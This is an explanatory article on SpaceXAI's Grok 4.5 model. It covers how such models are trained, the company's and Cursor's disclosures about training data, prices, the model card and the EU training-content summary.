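# Grok 4.5: what it was trained on, the professional work it was built for, and how it performed

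## What is Grok 4.5, and how is a model of its kind trained?

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, a program that continues a given text one small piece at a time. SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it on 8 July 2026. It belongs to the Grok series, which was started by Musk's start-up xAI and which users of the social network X can also ask questions. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor, the company that makes the Cursor AI code editor.

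Both companies aimed the model at work more than at conversation. SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), described a model for "coding, agentic tasks, and knowledge work". Agentic tasks are jobs that a model carries out in many steps using software tools. Knowledge work is the companies' term for office and professional work beyond programming, such as legal memos and spreadsheets. Cursor's own launch post, also titled *Introducing Grok 4.5*, called it the first model the editor company had built for more than software engineering. Musk called it "Opus-class". Axios' *Scoop* explained that Opus had until recently been the top model family of Anthropic, a rival company.

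### The company and the release

xAI lost its independence in stages. According to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026), SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and Musk said in May that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become SpaceXAI. Chizhik (2026), in *Grok 4.5 in Cursor Cuts Token Costs, EU Blocked*, dates the official change of name to 6 July, two days before the launch. Between those two dates SpaceX went public: it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in June, in what SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) called the biggest initial public offering on record. The new name may not last either. In October Musk told a user on X that the unit would become SpaceXSI, a change that Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked to President Trump's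 preference for the term "super intelligence".

The partnership with Cursor began in April. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), it allowed SpaceX either to invest $10 billion in Cursor or to buy it later in the year for $60 billion. Shortly after the stock listing, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor in an all-stock deal. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that the deal was expected to close in the third quarter, so the sale was probably not complete when the model was released, although some launch-day reports already treated Cursor as a SpaceX unit. By 21 September, Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) counted Cursor among SpaceX's recent acquisitions.

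Musk announced most of the steps towards release himself, on X. In late May he said that a model named V9, with 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output), had finished training. On 28 June he said that Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI had built on V9, was in private testing at SpaceX and his car company Tesla, and that further training was still improving it, as IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported. Early on 8 July he promised a public release the next day, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), but SpaceXAI launched the model later on 8 July.

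At launch, SpaceXAI withheld the model from users in the European Union, both in its own products and in its API console, the portal where developers connect their software to the model. SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* list the console's opening to EU users under 17 July. Chizhik attributed the delay to the duties that the EU's AI Act places on highly capable models. That is plausible, but Chizhik also noted that SpaceXAI had given no detailed reason.

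Grok 4.5 was SpaceXAI's newest flagship for only five weeks. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) reports that it scored 61 points on an index combining nine tests, compared with 56 for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September and was still the current model on 6 December, when *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026) reported only a rumoured launch date for its successor. Grok 4.5's scores therefore date from July 2026 and don't represent the current frontier.

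### Pretraining and the base model

SpaceXAI's launch announcement includes a sample request for developers to try. It asks the model to find and fix the bug in one line of JavaScript:

`function median(a){a.sort();return a[a.length/2]}`

The function should return the median, the middle value of a list of numbers, but it has several bugs. By default, JavaScript sorts numbers as if they were words, so 10 comes before 9. For a list of three numbers, the function looks up item 1.5, which does not exist. For a list of four, it returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. Fixing this function is enough to illustrate each stage of training.

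Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Engineers collect a vast amount of text, including code, and split it into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model receives the beginning of a passage, such as `function median(a){a.sort(`, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is 2.30 for a probability of 0.10 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.50. After each batch of text, the software adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens.

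To predict code well, a model has to learn the regularities in it, without anyone labeling the data or explaining what a median is. For instance, it may learn that a sort of numbers usually comes with a rule for comparing them, or that median functions usually treat lists of odd and even length separately. This training produces the base model, which Deutscher notes AI companies often reuse across several releases. Grok 4.5's base model was V9, and SpaceXAI then gave it what Musk called supplemental training, with data from Cursor added.

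A base model has learned only to continue text in a likely way. The internet contains many median functions with mistakes in them, so the model will sometimes make those mistakes when it writes code.

### Mixture of experts

Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. In a "dense" network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers are replaced by many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run. If *x* is the internal representation of the token, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert, the layer's output is the sum of *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*) over the chosen experts.

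Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses two for each token. The token `sort` might go to experts 7 and 31, and the bracket after it to experts 2 and 31. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because no one assigns the networks subjects such as law or chemistry. Their specialties emerge in training and often don't match any subject a person would recognise. This design saves computation because the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, although the servers must still hold all of them in memory.

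The figure of 1.5 trillion parameters is a total, and it comes from Musk, not from either company's launch post. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, repeated it as Musk's disclosure and added that the model is three times the size of its predecessor. Neither launch post gives the number of experts or the share of parameters active for each token, and without those the total is of little use for estimating how much computation an answer takes.

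### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers commonly run a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate prepared answers to sample prompts. According to SiliconANGLE, this stage is mainly used to put answers in a convenient form. For the median function, a training example might pair the request with a corrected version and two clear sentences explaining what was wrong.

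In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task without a prepared answer, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. The grader for the median function could be a short program that runs the repaired code on three lists and checks that it returns 2 for (3, 1, 2), 9 for (10, 9, 1) and 2.5 for (1, 2, 3, 4). An RL environment consists of the task, its files, the tools the model may use and the grading method.

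In one widely used version of the method, the model makes several attempts at the same task and the training software compares them. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two pass all three checks. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25. The two passing attempts score 0.75 above the average, and the six failing ones score 0.25 below it. The software raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so a useful task is one the model can solve some of the time but not always.

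Code suits this method because a computer can test it. A legal memo can't be tested that way, so developers often have a second language model grade such work against a list of criteria. The quality of the training is then limited by the quality of the criteria and the grader.

### Agents, tools and harnesses

So far the model has been given the faulty line. A programmer is more often told only about a symptom, such as a blank on the sales dashboard where a number should be, and the fault could be in any of several hundred files. To fix such a fault, the model has to act, but a language model by itself can only produce text.

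The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's request together with instructions and a list of tools, such as a file search, an editor and a terminal for running commands. SpaceXAI's technical documentation, *Grok 4.5*, lists the ability to use such tools as "function calling". The model writes a call in a fixed format, for example a search for the word "median". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's text. The model reads the result, requests the file, edits the line and runs the project's tests. If the test with four numbers still fails, the model reads the error message, adds the missing average and runs the tests again. When they pass, it reports to the user. A language model that works in such a loop is called an agent.

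The repair might take ten or twenty steps. The long tasks for which SpaceXAI and Cursor promoted Grok 4.5 take many more steps, often over hours, and each step depends on the ones before it. If the agent misreads the problem early on and doesn't notice, the mistake can spoil all its later work.

Harnesses, such as SpaceXAI's Grok Build and Cursor's editor, differ in their tools, instructions and error handling, and the same model can succeed in one and fail in another. Artificial Analysis therefore names the harness with each result in its comparison of coding agents, which includes Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex and Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code. A difference in results between two of these pairs may come from the models, the harnesses or both.

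### Specification and prices

Grok 4.5 accepts text and images and produces text. Developers can set its reasoning effort, roughly how much the model works through a problem before it answers, to low, medium or high. SpaceXAI reported that the model runs at 80 tokens per second.

Grok 4.5's context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is 500,000 tokens, half that of the earlier Grok 4.3. When the model works as an agent, the window has to hold its instructions, every file it has opened, the results of its commands and its own earlier steps. If a job outgrows the window, some of that text has to be removed or shortened. Since May, SpaceXAI has offered developers a function that condenses a long exchange, though it may leave out a detail that matters later.

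Prices depend on the number of tokens that the model reads (input) and writes (output).

| Price per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $6 |
| Grok 4.5, input above 200,000 tokens | $4 | $12 |
| Grok 4.5, fast variant in Cursor | $4 | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $1 | $6 |

The second row is based on Artificial Analysis's report that costs double for long inputs. SpaceXAI's documentation mentions only "different rates" for requests above 200,000 tokens. The prices of the two rival models are the ones Reuters reported on launch day.

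Input usually accounts for most of an agent's cost, because the harness resends the whole history at every step. Suppose the dashboard repair takes 20 steps, the first request holds 10,000 tokens, and each later request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. The model reads a total of 580,000 tokens, which costs $1.16. If it writes 500 tokens per step, its output costs 6 cents.

Most of that input is repetition, and SpaceXAI charges less for cached text, which its servers have kept from an earlier request. The documentation lists $0.30 per million cached tokens, while Artificial Analysis recorded $0.50 at launch. If every repeated token is billed at the $0.30 rate, the total falls from $1.22 to about 32 cents. Without caching, the surcharge raises the input cost of a single 300,000-token request from 60 cents to $1.20, and once an agent's history reaches that length, the higher rate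 applies to each further step.

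## What did the company say about the training data and the intended work?

On launch day, SpaceXAI and Cursor each described the training data in a few sentences. SpaceXAI said it had trained Grok 4.5 on datasets in "coding, science, engineering, and math", and had invested in cleaning the data as well as collecting it. In its launch post, Cursor mentioned trillions of tokens of data from its users, along with STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) tasks, research papers and "other knowledge work".

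| Subject | SpaceXAI's announcement | Cursor's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Datasets in coding | Trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering existing software and the work of developers with agents |
| Science and mathematics | Datasets in science, engineering and math | STEM tasks and research papers |
| Office and professional work | No data mentioned | "Other knowledge work" |
| Cleaning | Deduplication, quality scoring, selection by domain | No steps mentioned |
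| Breadth | A "high-coverage and high-signal" mixture | A mix deliberately broader than that of Composer 2.5, Cursor's previous model |
| Practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Software engineering and "other technical work" | Software engineering and "broader knowledge work" |

The accounts are compatible. The companies trained the model together and may have picked different details for different readers. The accounts differ most on office work. Cursor included some office work in its description of the training material, but none of the four subjects SpaceXAI listed obviously covers it. SpaceXAI's term "engineering" could also include work on bridges and circuits, but every engineering result in the company's post came from a software test.

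### How developers clean training data

SpaceXAI named its data-cleaning steps but didn't describe its methods. The steps are all common practice, and other developers have published the rules they used.

Deduplication removes repeated material. Programmers copy code from each other all the time, so the faulty median function from SpaceXAI's sample request might turn up in 500 projects. A model that trains on all 500 copies gets 500 lessons in the same mistake and may end up reciting it. Exact copies are easy to find, because software can compute a short fingerprint of every file and keep one file per fingerprint. Renaming the variable `a` to `values` changes the fingerprint, however, so developers also search for near-copies. One widely used method breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, three words and calculates how many of the runs two documents have in common. If *A* and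 *B* are the two sets of runs, the similarity is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is the number of runs that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in at least one. Take two 300-word pages that differ by a single word in the middle. Each has 298 runs, and three of those contain the changed word. The pages share 295 runs out of 301, so *J* is 0.98. A developer who keeps only one page of any pair above 0.8 would delete one of these.

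Quality scoring gives each document a number, and the developer removes low-scoring documents or gives them less weight. The score may come from a small model trained on examples of good and bad text. Such a model might give 0.1 to a page of search-engine keywords and 0.9 to a clear explanation of why JavaScript sorts 10 before 9, so a cut-off of 0.5 would keep only the explanation.

Simple rules can do the same job. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a published recipe for training coding models, uses pull requests from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. For the Python part of the data, the researchers used only projects that at least five users had starred. From those projects, they kept pull requests that maintainers had accepted, that a person rather than a bot had submitted, and that changed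 one to five Python files. About six million of thirteen million pull requests met those three rules.

Filters for AI agent records can remove much less. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), another open recipe, started with 859,176 agent records and removed 8,935, about 1%. Most of the removed records were unfinished (6,960), and nearly all the others showed an agent repeating itself until it failed (1,959). Careful filtering can therefore remove anywhere from half of a company's data to almost none, and SpaceXAI did not say how much its filters removed.

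Selecting by domain changes the proportions of the remaining data. Suppose a developer has 8 trillion tokens of general web text, 1.5 trillion of code and 0.5 trillion of science and mathematics, but can train on only 5 trillion. Sampling in proportion would give the model 4 trillion tokens of web text, 0.75 trillion of code and 0.25 trillion of science. A developer who wants a technical model might instead choose 2 trillion of web text, 2 trillion of code and 1 trillion of science. The model would then train on the code 1.3 times on average and the science twice, and three quarters of the web text would go unused. The developer would therefore be repeating chosen documents on purpose after deleting accidental copies. *Priming Base Models* describes a real case in which researchers cut back general tool-use records to give software engineering more weight.

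These steps can remove useful text from fields outside the chosen ones. Contracts repeat standard clauses almost word for word, so they can look like near-copies of each other. A scorer trained on good code and good scientific writing may also rate a loan agreement poorly. Whether this happened with Grok 4.5 depends on how SpaceXAI set its filters. The company says it aimed for a mixture with both high coverage and high signal, which requires a compromise because a stricter filter removes more unusual material along with the rubbish.

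### What a record of a developer and an agent contains

The most distinctive training data that either company disclosed came from Cursor. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* indicates what it might include. If a user turns off the editor's Privacy Mode, Cursor may store "codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets" and similar material, and may train models on it. A codebase is a program's full set of source files, and a prompt is a request the user types.

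A smaller public collection of the same kind, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), shows what such records look like. It contains almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Each record includes the developer's prompts, the agent's replies, and the agent's tool calls with their results. It also links the session to the code the developer saved to the project and marks whether the developer or the agent wrote each line. The developers volunteered, and about 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, so the collection is only a stand-in for Cursor's data.

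A record of work on the broken sales dashboard from the previous section would begin with the developer's report of the blank, followed by the agent's search, failed test and repair. The developer might then complain that a second chart, drawn from the same list, has its months out of order. The agent would find that JavaScript's sort rearranges the original list and change the code to sort a copy. The developer would delete an unnecessary comment and save the rest.

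The finished file contains a function that copies a list before sorting it, but no trace of the search, the failed test or the complaint about the second chart. A model that trains on the file alone can learn that careful programmers copy lists, but gets little help with finding out when a missing copy is the cause of a fault. *daVinci-Dev* makes this argument about pull requests, which show which files a developer changed but not how the developer found them, what else the developer read first or how test results shaped the later versions.

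To test that recipe, the researchers rebuilt 68.6 billion tokens of working steps from pull requests and added 3.1 billion tokens from agents running in real software projects, where the error messages were genuine. After further training, their models with 32 and 72 billion parameters solved 56.1% and 58.5% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. The models beat Kimi-Dev, the previous best open recipe of this type, with less than half as much data at this stage of training. The results support Cursor's case for recording the steps of the work as well as the finished code. They are weaker evidence for the value of developers' reactions, because most of the steps were reconstructed and no users were there to react.

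Cursor has data on those reactions that most others lack. Baumann and colleagues compared their collection with ten other public datasets of agents' work and found that none included prompts from people. In their own data, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back against its output in about half of all turns. Only 59.4% of the code agents produced remained in the saved version. The most common specific request was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). More than 45% of the agents' tool calls were terminal commands. A model trained only on finished programs would get very little data on this work.

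The records also contain plenty that a model shouldn't imitate, and pretraining on them teaches it to predict an agent's mistakes along with its correct steps. Developers' acceptance of code is an unreliable guide to its quality. Developers kept a larger share of the agents' output (65%) in sessions where agents wrote nearly all of the saved code, but Baumann and colleagues warned that those developers may have checked less. Code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves. In its announcement, Cursor didn't explain how it separated good sessions from bad ones.

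*SWE-Universe* (2026) collected 500,000 successful agent runs totalling 30 billion tokens, an average of 60,000 per run. If "trillions of tokens" means at least two trillion, Grok 4.5's data would amount to more than 33 million runs of that length. Cursor's product page for the model, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, describes the data as capturing "real developer-agent interactions", but the launch post says that the model also learns from existing software. A good part of the total is therefore probably source code, which would make the number of sessions smaller. The data would cover finance and law mainly where developers were writing software for banks or law firms.

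### A broader mix than Composer 2.5

Cursor contrasted Grok 4.5's training data with that of Composer 2.5, which it described as a coding specialist. Cursor had built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor followed the recipe it had published for the previous version and did not disclose the additional data.

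Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that recipe. The team continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on a "large code-dominated data mix", mostly with passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then with passages of up to 256,000 so that the model could handle longer material. Next, it gave the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, both on coding tasks. The aim was to match much more expensive models at programming while keeping running costs low. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists the later model at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, less than half of what Grok 4.5 costs.

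The report also describes an experiment on whether the data mix still matters after reinforcement learning. The team gave three copies of a smaller Qwen coding model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies that were better at predicting code after pretraining reached higher rewards after reinforcement learning. If this holds in other fields, a model pretrained on little legal or financial text would also gain less from practice tasks in those fields, which would be a good reason to broaden the mix. But the experiment covered only code, so applying the result to other fields is a guess.

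Composer 2.5 was already trained on more than code, because Cursor built it by specialising Kimi K2.5, a general model, through further training. A "broader" mix could still be mostly code, since a mix with 80% code is broader than one with 95%, and Cursor gave no percentages for either model.

Cursor kept offering its specialist model, Composer 2.5, alongside the broader Grok 4.5, and promised further models of Composer 2.5's size. When it introduced Composer 2.5, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation and the two companies' "combined data and training techniques". Cursor did not name that model then, but it was probably Grok 4.5.

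### The work the companies had in mind

Cursor said that Grok 4.5 could handle long tasks in software engineering, data science, finance and legal work, "or anything else you do on a computer". SpaceXAI described Excel models that draw on web research, use formulas across several sheets and include notes for later readers. It also mentioned editable PowerPoint diagrams built from the program's own shapes, and clear prose in Word. The sample request in this part of the post was for a five-slide quarterly business review.

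SpaceXAI cited Grok 4.5's first place on a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, as evidence of skill at office work. This was its only reference to law, and it did not mention finance by name.

| Kind of work | Who named it as a use | Who named it as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Both | Both |
| Data science | Cursor | Neither |
| Finance | Cursor | Neither |
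| Legal work | Cursor, and SpaceXAI through a test result | Neither |
| Excel, PowerPoint and Word files | SpaceXAI | Neither |
| Natural science and mathematics | Neither | Both |

Neither company named a finance or legal dataset. The announcements mention both fields as work that customers could give to the model. In the descriptions of the training data, they could at most fall under Cursor's "other knowledge work", a phrase broad enough to include court judgments and annual reports but also consultants' slides or technical manuals. Both companies trained the model on science and mathematics, but neither advertised it for laboratory research or proving theorems. One likely reason for including these subjects is that their problems have answers a computer can check, and developers commonly hope that practice on them improves a model's reasoning elsewhere.

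Grok 4.5 may still have learned some law and finance. Any large collection of web text contains statutes, court opinions and company filings, and some of that material presumably passed SpaceXAI's filters. But the announcements give more reason to expect that the model can open a folder of documents, work through it in many steps and produce a file in the right format than that it knows the leading cases in a field of law. A lawyer who hears that a company trained a model on legal data may expect it to know those cases.

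Several press reports missed this distinction. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026), in *Canadian Lawyer*, describes a legal model in its headline and adds below it that the model was also designed for finance tasks. The article quotes Cursor on its coding data, the STEM tasks, the research papers and the other knowledge work, but none of the quotations mentions legal material. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that the model extended into "legal, financial, and cybersecurity workflows", as if these were three comparable specialities.

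Some coverage seems to have included cybersecurity because of a misreading. Cursor had said that it added safeguards, meaning restrictions on misuse, because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. A report by So said the safeguards were meant to enhance those abilities, and The Next Web's *Musk's SpaceXAI ships 'Opus-class' Grok 4.5 to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic* listed "cybersecurity features" next to legal and financial work. Reuters stayed closer to SpaceXAI's text, describing a model for coding and agentic tasks and mentioning the filtering, deduplication and quality scoring.

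### Bankers and lawyers as trainers

Better evidence of specialist training material comes from outside the launch announcements. *Musk's xAI hiring credit experts, bankers to teach Grok finance* (Arroyo, Bloomberg, 16 March 2026) described a series of postings on xAI's website for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts. They would work as "AI tutors", the company's name for the people who prepare training data and correct Grok's answers. They were to teach the model financial modelling in areas such as distressed investing, the syndication of leveraged loans (sharing out loans to heavily indebted companies among lenders) and mortgage-backed securities. According to Entrepreneur, one posting for a finance tutor asked for at least a master's degree in a related field and offered up to $100 an hour. xAI had also recruited accountants, and Musk had advertised Grok's ability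 to help with taxes.

There is less material on law. xAI's *AI Tutor* posting for a legal specialist offered $80 to $120 an hour to produce accurately labelled data. Another xAI posting sought someone to annotate data on contract analysis, regulatory compliance, legal research and dispute resolution. Neither posting is dated, and the first has closed, so they may come from the period before Grok 4.5 or relate to a much earlier model.

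On 3 June, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI had stopped recruiting professionals to train Grok. The recruitment push had begun at the start of the year and had extended to scientists and comedians. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the human data team had a new head and still included hundreds of experts in subjects "from finance to science".

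A job posting proves only that a company wants to hire. The June report is stronger evidence because it confirms that finance experts were working on Grok a month before the launch. Given the dates, their work could have gone into either V9 or the further training that followed it in June. However, none of these reports connects that work to Grok 4.5, and the companies didn't mention human experts when they described the model's data. Some finance-specific training is therefore likely, but its amount and effect are unknown. The undated law postings show little more than that law-specific training was possible.

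### The search for business customers

The companies had commercial reasons to build a coding model and to advertise it for finance and law. Coding tools had become a major source of revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI had fallen behind. In March, The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reported that Musk had admitted this at a conference and wanted to catch up by the middle of 2026. Musk also hired two senior leaders from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who reported directly to him.

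Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because it was less effective, and that some xAI employees wrote code with Anthropic's Claude. The report appeared on 22 April, as SpaceX's partnership with Cursor began. The company's first coding agent, Grok Build, followed on 14 May, and Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) called it xAI's initial push into professional coding. Cursor brought resources the company lacked, including data. Diego Pasini, who led the tutors until June, had told a staff meeting in February that training data was one of the bottlenecks. Until then, Grok had relied heavily on posts from X, which contain few examples of people fixing large programs.

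Finance offered a second group of customers. Much of xAI's revenue had come from Musk's other companies, Arroyo reported, and rivals were already selling tools for market analysis and investment memos. SpaceX's stock listing gave it unusual leverage over banks. PYMNTS's *xAI Pursues Finance Sector Growth Before SpaceX IPO* cited an April report that SpaceX was requiring banks, law firms and other advisers seeking a role in the listing to subscribe to Grok. Some banks had agreed to spend millions of dollars and had begun connecting Grok to their IT systems. Subscriptions sold this way are poor evidence of demand, but they made Grok available to the professionals Cursor's launch post later addressed.

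Axios reported that SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity that it leases to Anthropic and Google, and that it may have to choose between running its models and collecting rent as its own needs grow. The Information's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* described the launch as a sign that the company was still trying to build a regular AI business alongside the leasing, although it had come late to coding models. The advertising has since become broader. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, from September, promotes the current model for "long-running coding and knowledge work" and lists documents, spreadsheets and presentations as the office work.

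## What about the training data remains undisclosed?

In their launch announcements, SpaceXAI and Cursor named subjects in the training data and steps for cleaning it, but they didn't give any subject's share of the data or name any source other than Cursor. They didn't mention licences, a cutoff date (after which the model has seen no new data) or the amount of synthetic (AI-generated) data. Neither company mentioned buying or commissioning financial or legal documents. SpaceXAI has since filled some of these gaps by publishing a model card and two versions of a summary required by EU law.

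The share of training data from each field matters a great deal to a bank. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, financial text could make up 1%, or 100 billion tokens, or 0.01%, or one billion, and a salesperson could describe either amount as "financial data". The kind of text also matters, because public financial writing consists largely of finished reports, while the working spreadsheet behind a leveraged loan usually stays inside the bank. If SpaceXAI had bought or commissioned such spreadsheets, the model would have been trained on examples of the work bankers do.

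A law firm would want to know the sources of the training data and its cutoff date. American court opinions are of limited use to a practice in Singapore, and a model whose training data ends in January may cite a rule repealed in March. Licences also matter to customers, because a copyright dispute could disrupt a model they depend on.

Researchers need these details to explain test results. If they don't know how much legal text went in, they can't tell whether a good legal score reflects knowledge of law or practice at handling files. Without a list of sources, they can't check for contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. Cursor disclosed one such accident, in which a snapshot of its own code ended up in the training data. The amount of synthetic data matters because a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's mistakes.

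### The model card

A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, test results and safeguards, usually with a few lines on training. The day after Grok 4.5 launched, Handy AI noted in *Model Drop* that the model had no card, although Grok 4 and 4.1 did, and advised against using it for regulated work that needs a card to pass review. Grok 4 had also launched without a card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and xAI published one later.

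This time SpaceXAI took six days to publish a model card. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, states in a single sentence on data sources that SpaceXAI pretrained the model on "publicly available data, data generated internally", and other data to which it had secured the necessary rights. The card gives January 2026 as the pretraining cutoff, and a footnote adds that the model received supplemental training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data". SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July, changing several test results but not the passage on data.

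SpaceXAI also cautions in the card that it does not intend the model for autonomous high-stakes decisions in fields such as law and finance without human oversight and expert checks. The launch announcements did not include this caution.

In August, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 had generated worked examples in STEM, software engineering and knowledge work for fine-tuning the next model, Grok 4.6, and that automated checks had screened out faulty ones. It also reported that the supplemental training used data from as late as June 2026. The Grok 4.5 card has no comparable account.

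### The EU summary of training content

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model must fill in a standard form on what it trained the model on, and make the form public. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, is much more detailed than the card. The company, which filed under its legal name xAI LLC, ticked the highest size band for every medium: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also ticked "yes" for every kind of source on the form:

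- public datasets
- licensed text and images
- private datasets from other third parties
- pages that its own web crawler gathered between January 2024 and June 2026
- user data
- synthetic data
- other material that xAI and third parties created

Audio and video are odd inclusions because Grok 4.5 accepts only text and images. xAI may have trained the model on transcripts, or it may have described the data for the whole Grok family. If it described the whole family's data, its other answers are also less informative about Grok 4.5.

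xAI mentioned law in the form but not finance. It gave "legal and official documents" as an example of the public text it had used, and legal and government resources as one kind of website it had crawled. Grok 4.5 therefore did train on legal text, which outsiders could only guess from the announcements. xAI did not give the amount, the countries or the courts. Nor did it name the subjects of the licensed text, which could include law reports or market data, or neither.

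The form also strengthens the evidence that human experts contributed. xAI listed data from "users and contractors" in its description of the training text. The second version of SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 12 August and also covering Grok 4.6, adds that the company's employees and tutors create training data where suitable data does not exist. That description fits the bankers xAI was recruiting in March, but SpaceXAI did not name the tutors' subjects.

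xAI reported that it had not signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes commitments to respect copyright holders' opt-outs. It wrote that it respects opt-out signals anyway, such as those from X users who have opted out of training. In the August version, SpaceXAI added that it follows websites' instructions not to train on their content and consults a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude.

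xAI avoided the question in some of its answers. In the field for large public datasets, it named none and referred to "publicly available sources from the Internet". In the field for the most relevant domain names, it listed kinds of website, such as patent databases and community sites, but no domains. The August version names one domain, the social network X.

The omission of Cursor is harder to explain. On the day Cursor announced trillions of tokens of its own data, xAI wrote "Not applicable" in the field for publicly known private datasets from third parties. In the August version, SpaceXAI mentioned Cursor data only for the further training that produced Grok 4.6, although its model card confirms that Grok 4.5 was trained on such data too. The company may have counted the Cursor data under another heading, but the EU forms alone don't show that Grok 4.5 was trained on it.

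| Missing at launch | What SpaceXAI disclosed later | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each field | Nothing | Every percentage |
| Named sources | Posts on X, the company's own web crawler | All other websites and datasets |
| Licences | It licensed some text and images | Sellers, subjects and amounts |
| Cutoff date | January 2026 for pretraining, June 2026 for the newest data | Which subjects the newer data cover |
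| Synthetic data | It used some in every medium, partly from Grok 4.3 | The amount |
| Finance and legal documents | Public legal documents, work by contractors | Whether it bought or commissioned any |

The two dates are compatible if the newer data went into the supplemental training, as SpaceXAI reported for Grok 4.6. A lawyer still can't assume that the training data covers the law as of June, because the newer data may be mostly code. Cursor's share of the total is also uncertain. Two trillion tokens would be a fifth of 10 trillion but a twentieth of 40 trillion, and the top size band has no upper limit.

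### Whose Cursor sessions could the companies use?

Under Cursor's terms, whether it may train on a user's data depends on the editor's Privacy Mode. Cursor promises not to train on the data of users who turn it on, but may use everyone else's to "train our models". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes this wording in its *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor refers both to users who "enable" Privacy Mode and to users who "choose to turn off" the setting, so it is unclear whether it is on by default. Cursor's separate privacy policy, which ConductAtlas also quotes, allows training where users have "explicitly agreed" to it.

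Companies with confidential code have the strongest reason to turn Privacy Mode on, so Cursor's training data probably contains little software from banks and more from individuals and small firms. Cursor has given no breakdown of the users.

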